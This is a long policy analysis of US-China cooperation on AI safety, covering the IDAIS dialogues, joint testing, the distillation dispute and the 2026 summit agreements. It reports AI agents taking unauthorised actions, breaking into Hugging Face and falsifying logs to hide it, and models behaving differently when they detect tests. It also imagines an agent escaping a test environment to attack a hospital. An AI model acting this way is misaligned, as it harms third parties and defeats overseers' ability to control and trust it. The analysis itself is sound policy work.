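Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the scientists' movement against nuclear war. The comparison is useful because historians have had decades to study what the earlier dialogue achieved. It is also flattering, and the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, has a reason to favor it because the institute co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

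In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Twenty-two scientists, including the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed. Chinese scientists stopped attending a few years later and returned only in the 1980s.

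The clearest example of Pugwash's influence concerns nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check whether tremors were earthquakes or secret underground tests. The Soviet government considered inspectors spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the number of inspections needed. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a few such stations in a letter to President Kennedy. But the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 didn't cover underground tests.

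The other famous case is missile defence. From 1964, American scientists at Pugwash argued that a shield against missiles would only make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument in 1967, but in 1972 Moscow signed a treaty that strictly limited such shields. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace such ideas from the scientists' meetings into Soviet policy, and gave the scientists part of the credit. Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the expense of the shields and fear of America's technical lead.

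Evangelista also noted that outsiders had few ways into the Soviet system, but that an idea could have a lot of influence once it reached someone near the top. China's system is similar in this respect, and IDAIS has good access there. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and two staff members of the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, signed the Shanghai statement. Access in Washington is a bigger problem. Jerome Wiesner attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. IDAIS's published accounts of its first four meetings describe briefings for senior Chinese officials but mention none for serving American ones.

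The parallel with the physicists of 1962 is weaker when it comes to shared technical knowledge. AI researchers do read one another's papers and hear about new results quickly. AISI reported in August 2026 that American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, and nine days later Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua, discussed the result in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. But the physicists could say fairly precisely what a seismometer would detect, and nobody can yet say as precisely when a test would detect deception by a model. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie mentioned that systems may behave differently once they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that the data for an arms-control negotiation on AI don't exist, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*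 (2026). He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

Much of the best knowledge about AI also belongs to companies, which guard it from domestic and foreign competitors. The Soviet and American governments, by contrast, owned their weapons programmes, so each could decide by itself what to disclose.

Pugwash took five years to produce the black boxes and fifteen to reach the missile treaty. By that standard, it's too early to call IDAIS a failure. But the London signatories expected serious harm within a year, so an approach that takes fifteen years may be too slow for the dangers they describe.

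### Whether officials have taken up the proposals

Several official Chinese texts resemble the IDAIS statements, but most of the similarities have simpler explanations than the scientists' influence. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 came four months after the Beijing meeting and calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in AI (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, English text, 2024). The same four qualities, including the "controllability" that might seem to respond to the scientists' warnings, appear in the same order in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government published in October 2023, before the first IDAIS statement. TC260 likewise presents its 2024 safety framework as a way to carry out that Initiative.

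Emergency planning is a closer match. The Venice signatories asked governments to share incident reports and prepare contingency plans. Ten months later the World AI Conference published an action plan that included emergency response, a global framework for sharing threat information, and mutual recognition of safety tests. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) again called for risk warnings and emergency response. However, China's cybersecurity law has had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response since 2017, so officials who wanted to control a new technology would probably have started with emergency planning even without the Venice meeting.

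People can also mean different things by similar words. In July 2026, Xi Jinping made his first known mention of "loss of control" in connection with AI, but experts in DigiChina's *Forum* were not sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal had used "human control" in a wider sense that includes protecting people's judgement and power. A country could pursue that aim by limiting how far officials rely on chatbots, without testing whether any model resists shutdown.

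The idea of red lines reached the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, through two people who had signed IDAIS statements. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits Zhang Ya-Qin with calling for research to define red lines and Brian Tse with proposing an international effort to set them. In September 2025 a much larger group of more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates, was still asking governments to agree on red lines, according to CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).

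The most likely practical effect of these dialogues is a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines, and early-warning indicators that come before them, for dangers including hacking, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. This closely resembles the Beijing and Venice statements combined. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory later tested 18 models against the framework, according to Concordia AI.

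Even this framework may have had other sources. Zhou Bowen, the head of the laboratory, had proposed yellow and red lines for AI two months before the Venice meeting, though after the one in Beijing. Western companies were already using thresholds in their safety policies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024 used language similar to that of the Seoul summit pledge, so ideas were reaching China through official and commercial channels too. The dialogues probably contributed to the framework, because the same people took part in both, but the laboratory might well have written something similar without the dialogues.

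Better proof of influence would be a memoir or internal document in which an official credits a briefing, or an official text containing an unusual detail that first came up in a dialogue, as the black boxes did. The phrase "human control" is too common to trace. The demand that a third of research budgets go to safety would have been easy to recognise, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese documents compared here.

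### Objections to the dialogues

Many Western critics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely about their own government. In public they generally can't, and confidentiality rules offer limited protection to someone whose career depends on the state. But the IDAIS statements go well beyond Chinese policy. The signatories asked for compulsory registration and outside audits of frontier models when China required neither for dangers such as loss of control. The London requests on open models would affect Chinese developers most, and Yao and Zhang attended that meeting. Western participants aren't entirely independent either. The Shanghai signatories included an Anthropic employee and an adviser to xAI.

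Beijing may also give up very little when Chinese scientists sign these statements. Carnegie Endowment researchers thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and it may tolerate IDAIS for the same reason. The statements are therefore good evidence of what the scientists believe, but not of what their government will do.

The meetings draw partly on the same few people. According to the lists IDAIS published, 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements, and only six signed all four. Two of the six, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, run the organisations behind the meetings. But 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed before. Continuity helps people trust each other and talk frankly, but it becomes a problem when outsiders treat each new statement as fresh evidence of agreement. Yao, Tse and Zeng Yi also signed NTI's *Statement on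 Biosecurity Risks*, on the dangers of combining AI and biology, and at least eight IDAIS signatories sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that Toby Ord of Oxford University found remarkable agreement in Beijing, but organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think the risks are exaggerated are less likely to be invited or to come.

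Critics are right that the statements bind no company. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, two months before his company signed the Seoul commitments. He may have supported both because he was already interested in safety. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had by then joined the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A year later, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model still never refused when CAISI asked it for working attacks. American companies have done no better at respecting the red line on cyberattacks, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed. The scientists seem to have learned from this, since they asked for legal duties in London.

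Security officials may worry that talks help the other side to gather intelligence. That risk is small when scientists discuss whether governments should register models. It grows when they discuss how a particular model finds software flaws or designs a pathogen, so the London agenda needed more care than the one at Ditchley. Organisers can restrict sessions on such capabilities to published work. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested at the October event that governments begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of public information about incidents, and the same rule would suit scientists.

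People who believe the contest is real also suspect that China uses talks to gain time. An unofficial group has no chips or treaties to offer, so it can delay a government only if that government chooses to wait for it. Either government could do most of what the London signatories wanted without waiting for the other, such as testing models for hacking ability or protecting its power grid. Sharing warnings about attacks across borders, however, requires both governments. Chan thought official talks mattered because people in China need a "green light from the top" before they can engage. The two governments had already agreed to hold official talks in November 2026, around the time of Xi's state visit to the United States in late September.

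## Joint technical work and what can be shared safely

Scientists can sign a statement together without revealing anything about their own country's AI. Joint technical work is riskier, because knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, expose secrets or show an attacker where a system is weak. For example, an American who helps a Beijing laboratory control its models may also be helping it sell them, and a Chinese engineer who explains to a rival how a model failed may also be telling them how to break it.

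### Four ways that cooperation can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger depends on the type of research. They list four things that could go wrong:

- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could improve the rival's AI more than one's own.
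- It could expose other national secrets. To study how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, researchers would need to know a lot about those networks.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research: verification (methods for checking claims about AI systems), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared tools and computing power), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

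| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

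None of the 16 ratings is worse than moderate, but they are the judgements of 22 researchers, and nobody has measured the risks. All 22 work at Western institutions, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the IDAIS meetings. A Chinese developer might rate evaluations as more dangerous, since some Chinese experts suspect that joint tests would help Americans gather intelligence. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area for later research, so work with a low rating is fairly safe to share but could still be useless.

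### Why verification and protocols do well

Verifying a developer's claim only requires confirming or refuting what the developer has already said. If a company states that it trained a model on a particular set of documents, a verifier learns only whether that is true, while an investigator who had to work out from scratch what data the company used would learn a great deal about its methods. Neither verifying such a statement nor checking how much computing power went into a training run is likely to improve anyone's models.

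Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty let one another's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed beforehand. A device in a data centre might likewise report how much computing a training run used but nothing about the model. Engineers have proposed such devices, but the technology is at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering.

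Some risk remains. An inspector visiting a data centre may learn about its chips and security systems, and a country that helps design the verification tools could hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws in them.

Dodge and Hochberg argue against arms control partly because, they claim, nobody could check whether China was complying. Even someone who finds that convincing has a reason to support joint research on verification, because if the checks don't work, both governments will find out before they sign anything.

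Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. This also limits their value, since neither country learns much from them. Their main benefit is that laboratories using the same procedures can interpret each other's results. Shared protocols also carry a political risk. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say this helps Chinese authorities justify imposing standards on foreign companies after Chinese interests have pushed those standards through the UN's telecommunications agency. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

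### Reporting incidents in the same way

Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that companies keep quiet about. A shared vocabulary and reporting format would help researchers compare failures across the two countries. Each report might include the kind of system involved, what it did, whether its operators could stop it and how much damage it caused.

The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, which is harder because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security. A reporting form with separate entries for loss of control, hacking and help with biological weapons would let them share information without accepting or disputing each other's political categories.

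Researchers can share a blank incident-report form without revealing secrets or making any model more capable, but completed reports carry risks. If a report identifies the software flaw that let an agent escape, readers could use it to repeat the escape until someone fixes the flaw. The first report could therefore give only the type of failure, and the details could follow after the fix. A government could also use a rival's honest report as an excuse for sanctions, so companies will probably start with incidents that are already public.

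Each side would reveal that its systems fail and roughly how often. Americans would learn more about failures such as the Chinese agents that crashed their own company's systems, and Chinese developers could learn from cases like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face before their own agents reach the same level. Chinese companies may need official permission to take part, though, as Z.ai's handling of its list of software flaws suggests.

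### Testing for dangerous biological knowledge

A joint biology test is harder to arrange. It consists of questions, correct answers, techniques for getting a model's best performance, and a threshold at which the result becomes alarming. The questions and answers are the most dangerous part, because the experts who write them must record which steps in making a pathogen are difficult and how to get past them.

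The techniques are also sensitive because those that bring out a model's hidden abilities in a test can improve the product too. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" improves its answers, which makes it useful in tests, and is also why some developers have built it into their models' standing instructions. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical score could guide someone trying to build a dangerous model by showing whether they were getting closer.

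So the two countries shouldn't write a single test together. Each could write its own, keep the questions secret and run it on the same few open models, which anyone can download. If both tests ranked the models the same way, each country would have some reason to trust the other's results on models that only one of them can examine. Each would reveal its general method and a ranking of public models, and gain an independent check on its own test. If the rankings differed, it would be hard to find out why without showing someone the questions.

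Technology may eventually make closer cooperation possible. Researchers have tried out secure computing environments that let an evaluator run a test on a company's model without exposing the questions. NIST, which houses CAISI, lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that has worked on such environments. A Chinese developer would still have to trust the hardware and software, so the two countries would probably need to verify the environment together first.

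### Training models to be more obedient

Safety and capability are hardest to separate when researchers train a model to do what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. RLHF can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as an example of safety research that also improves performance. They don't rate training methods as a separate area, but the four risks apply to these methods too.

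Suppose an American laboratory discovers a much better method and shares it with a Chinese one. The American laboratory reveals the recipe and perhaps some of its training data. The Chinese laboratory gets a safer model that customers also prefer, without paying for the research. The Americans benefit because a Chinese system becomes less likely to escape its operators' control. If the method saves two months of work and the American lead is six months, sharing it gives up a third of that lead.

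Training a model to obey also doesn't protect against an operator with bad intentions. The same training can make a model refuse to discuss Taiwan, or make it carry out an attacker's orders more reliably. All the risks of sharing an unpublished method are therefore real, except perhaps the exposure of other national secrets.

But laboratories often publish such methods anyway. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the RLHF paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite, came from Peking University. Western researchers who compare results on a public method with its Chinese inventors give away very little. If a method is secret, a laboratory can still share a test of whether a model obeys, for example by accepting shutdown, and let its partner work out how to pass it. Developers tend to work hard to improve their scores on well-known tests, which would be useful here.

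### What nuclear rivals shared

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Citing Jeffrey Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why this one was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

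In AI, too, simple safety technology is easier to share. A laboratory can explain in a page why an agent should need a person's approval before it connects to an outside network. A method of detecting deception from the activity inside a model is harder to share because the partner may have to examine the model to learn how the method works, as with a lock built deep into a warhead. Political goodwill makes laboratories more willing to explain such a system, but it remains complicated to describe.

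The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They were testing whether a measurement that both governments would have to rely on was accurate enough, not helping each other build better weapons. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control to progress.

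In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former head of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, describes how the two countries worked together after the political opening of the early 1970s. Their cooperation covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. He describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn and the United States as pre-eminent in all these fields. A country that far ahead can teach a lot without losing its lead. American AI developers are only about half a year ahead, so they have more reason to worry about what they share, but they also have more to learn from Chinese colleagues.

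According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue. Competition could also disrupt a joint AI testing centre, so its founders should make sure that each country can use the centre's methods alone if the other leaves.

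### Documents that scientists have written together

Chinese and Western scientists already write research agendas together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated the agenda after a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

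Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei contributed, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two months earlier, the NeurIPS sanctions rule had seemed to exclude Huawei from peer review. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also contributed, but nobody from CAISI did.

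The 2026 agenda gives more weight than the first to helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, because recent incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. It calls for better ways to test models that can detect testing, safeguards that still work after users retrain an open model, and wider screening of DNA orders. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. The report compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and draws on the practices of leading developers. This is close to what Bucknall and colleagues mean by a shared protocol.

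In their 2026 Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the results "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That is too optimistic for some of their own priorities, such as deliberately retraining open models for harm to see what they could do, and writing harder tests of hacking ability. They do make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but a dangerous test can be sensitive without belonging to any company. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings suggest more caution about such evaluations. The two works are not independent, since Bucknall contributed to the agenda and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both.

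*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what researchers know about general-purpose AI and its risks. Its named contributors include Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi, as well as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, took part in the 2024 interim edition. A literature review carries little risk because most of the evidence is already public. The report can still be useful to Chinese scientists, who can cite it at home as a document that Chinese experts helped to write.

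Fewer scientists cooperate on experiments than on agendas. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers and kept that place until their data end in 2022. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data stop before the recent rise in Chinese safety research, so they don't show whether joint papers have kept up with it.

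### How two governments tested a Chinese model

Governments have gone further than most academics in testing models together, but mainly with allies. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. A month earlier, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members did not include China, published a pilot exercise that used British and Singaporean testing software. Sharing such software is fairly safe because it doesn't have to contain dangerous test questions.

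UK AISI and CAISI later jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The first part used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack in stages. It has to reach the faulty code, make the program crash, read and change the computer's memory, take control of the order in which the program runs, and finally run code of its own choosing, which would let an attacker hijack the target.

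Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. Kimi K3 didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

In the second part, the institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two most successful models completed it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

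A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide than the single success. The simulation was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure that a route through existed. The institutes switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full capabilities, so the comparison doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

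UK AISI and CAISI name no Chinese partner. A joint test with Moonshot might have achieved more, because the company could add protections to every copy only before it published the weights, and the results came out four days before it was due to do so. Moonshot's engineers could also have explained which safeguards they intended the model to have. To take part, they would have had to believe that the institutes wanted to fix the model's weaknesses and not just publicize them.

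### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's other reports give a Chinese developer some reason to doubt that. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 tests. CAISI found that the Chinese models were more expensive to use and much easier to hijack, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. The evaluation served the American AI Action Plan, which aims to assess foreign AI and secure American leadership.

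When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it again went beyond safety. It found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, and reported that people had downloaded the model in its first month only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1. Download figures don't show whether a model is dangerous, and including them makes the report look like a review of a competitor's product, although American officials have a legitimate interest in what foreign models output and how widely they spread.

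CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the American frontier. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. Each side has an interest in its figure, and they may also have used different tests. If two countries can't agree on how capable a model is, they will struggle to agree on whether it has crossed a danger threshold.

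CAISI's safety findings can still be correct despite this. A company that lets an easily hijacked agent read its email is at risk regardless of who paid for the test. CAISI could make its findings easier to accept in China by sending safety results to the developer first and publishing them separately from market comparisons. The two governments' plan to exchange testing practices would offer one way to do this.

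### The dispute over distillation

Safety research has become part of a dispute about theft because testing a model and distilling it both involve sending it many questions and recording the answers. In distillation, a competitor then trains another model on those answers.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He claimed that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, along with tricks to get past the models' restrictions, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Google had reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare found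 the proposed measures underwhelming.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the distillation probably took place with the Chinese government's knowledge.

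China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It said American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively, and accused the US government of using security agencies to protect private business. The ministry threatened countermeasures but repeated that China was willing to discuss AI with the United States. Global Times objected that the agencies had accused Chinese companies without publishing any evidence.

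Reuters has since found some public evidence of distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports the agency's review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe the practice as part of mainstream industry. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They built 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

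These documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but they don't show that distillation is central to anyone's strategy. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. The stronger American complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of use. The ministry's reply largely avoids that complaint by calling some of the terms unfair. OpenAI has linked part of an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot, while Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Both statements could be true, since an attempt to copy a model doesn't prove that copying produced the gains.

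Defences against distillation can also hinder safety research. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic now restricts users from editing a conversation's history, because editing could help them extract the model's reasoning. Safety researchers also edit these histories, for example by changing one step in a model's reasoning to see whether the final answer depends on it. An evaluator who tries thousands of ways to get past a model's restrictions looks very much like a distiller. The American user terms that the ministry complained about, which shut out whole regions, can also stop a Chinese safety researcher from testing an American model at all.

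Developers could deal with part of this by registering outside testers, limiting their queries and forbidding them to train models on the answers. They could keep records and close the account of anyone who broke the rules. A Chinese researcher at a university would be easier to admit than one at a competing company, though the answers could still end up at such a company.

Shared computing power has also become harder to arrange. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has covered certain data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An international cluster for safety research, which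 Bucknall and colleagues considered in 2025, would attract suspicion in Washington because anyone who could train a model on it might use it to evade the rule. A smaller cluster that only tested finished models would be easier to justify, since testing usually takes far less computing power than training.

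## What official talks change for researchers

Researchers can compare tests and write agendas without a treaty, but their governments limit how they can work together. A scientist needs a visa to attend a meeting abroad and may need a licence to share a restricted model or chip. She also needs a government policy that her university can point to if someone accuses her of helping a rival. Her advice about a dangerous model achieves little unless an official is responsible for reading it and can act on it. Official talks between the United States and China could help with all of this, and the two governments began talking about AI again in 2026.

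### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he is describing his own side's work. The Chinese foreign ministry's public summary called the exchange professional and constructive. It also said that China had objected to American restrictions, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance.

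In both accounts, China raised the chip controls. McGuire thinks this was a distraction, while Beijing considers it part of the subject. If McGuire is right about who attended, the American experts had few Chinese counterparts with whom they could compare tests.

Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as War on the Rocks (2026) quotes it. The statement doesn't define control or give either country a way to check whether the other is complying. McGuire calls it sensible but doubts it can serve as a model, because he can't think of another military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

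### The summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of talks but announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the two sides discussed the idea without formalising it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks on AI. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this round the "first dialogue" on AI, despite the earlier talks in Geneva, and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations.

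Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House a few days later. Their governments described it in similar but not identical words.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
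| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | People take part in military decisions | AI remains under human control |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump's officials use "SI" as another name for AI, but researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. Under the researchers' definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover the agents that broke into websites in 2026. The officials who run the channel should agree on a definition before it is used.

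Bessent described the plan on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This part of the official agenda is closest to researchers' own work. According to German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Chinese developers already register their models and the Trump administration has set up a nominally voluntary review before release, so the two governments would have practices to compare.

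Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as reporting a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

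Bessent's version seems to contradict McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a special case, but it doesn't yet refute it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is "involved" in the decision but may not have time to notice a mistake. Either army could keep an unwritten promise that allows this without changing much. Researchers could use invented scenarios to measure how often people in the officer's position catch errors.

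The incident channel made less visible progress. The governments had agreed in September to establish it, but after the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, whose scope and operation were still unclear. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that preparations were again being made through the trade consultations. Public reports up to early December do not confirm whether it took place.

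### An AI agent in a foreign hospital

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the channel would probably cover incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an incident could start with an American company testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent could escape the test environment, enter a hospital network in Chengdu and lock the patient records two days later.

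Somebody has to detect the intrusion. The hospital's technicians can see that it comes from rented servers abroad, but a criminal or a spy could also have rented them. The company's logs could explain what happened, if the company checks them and they are accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. That attack began on 11 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A government that suspects a foreign attack on its hospitals is unlikely to wait nine days for an explanation.

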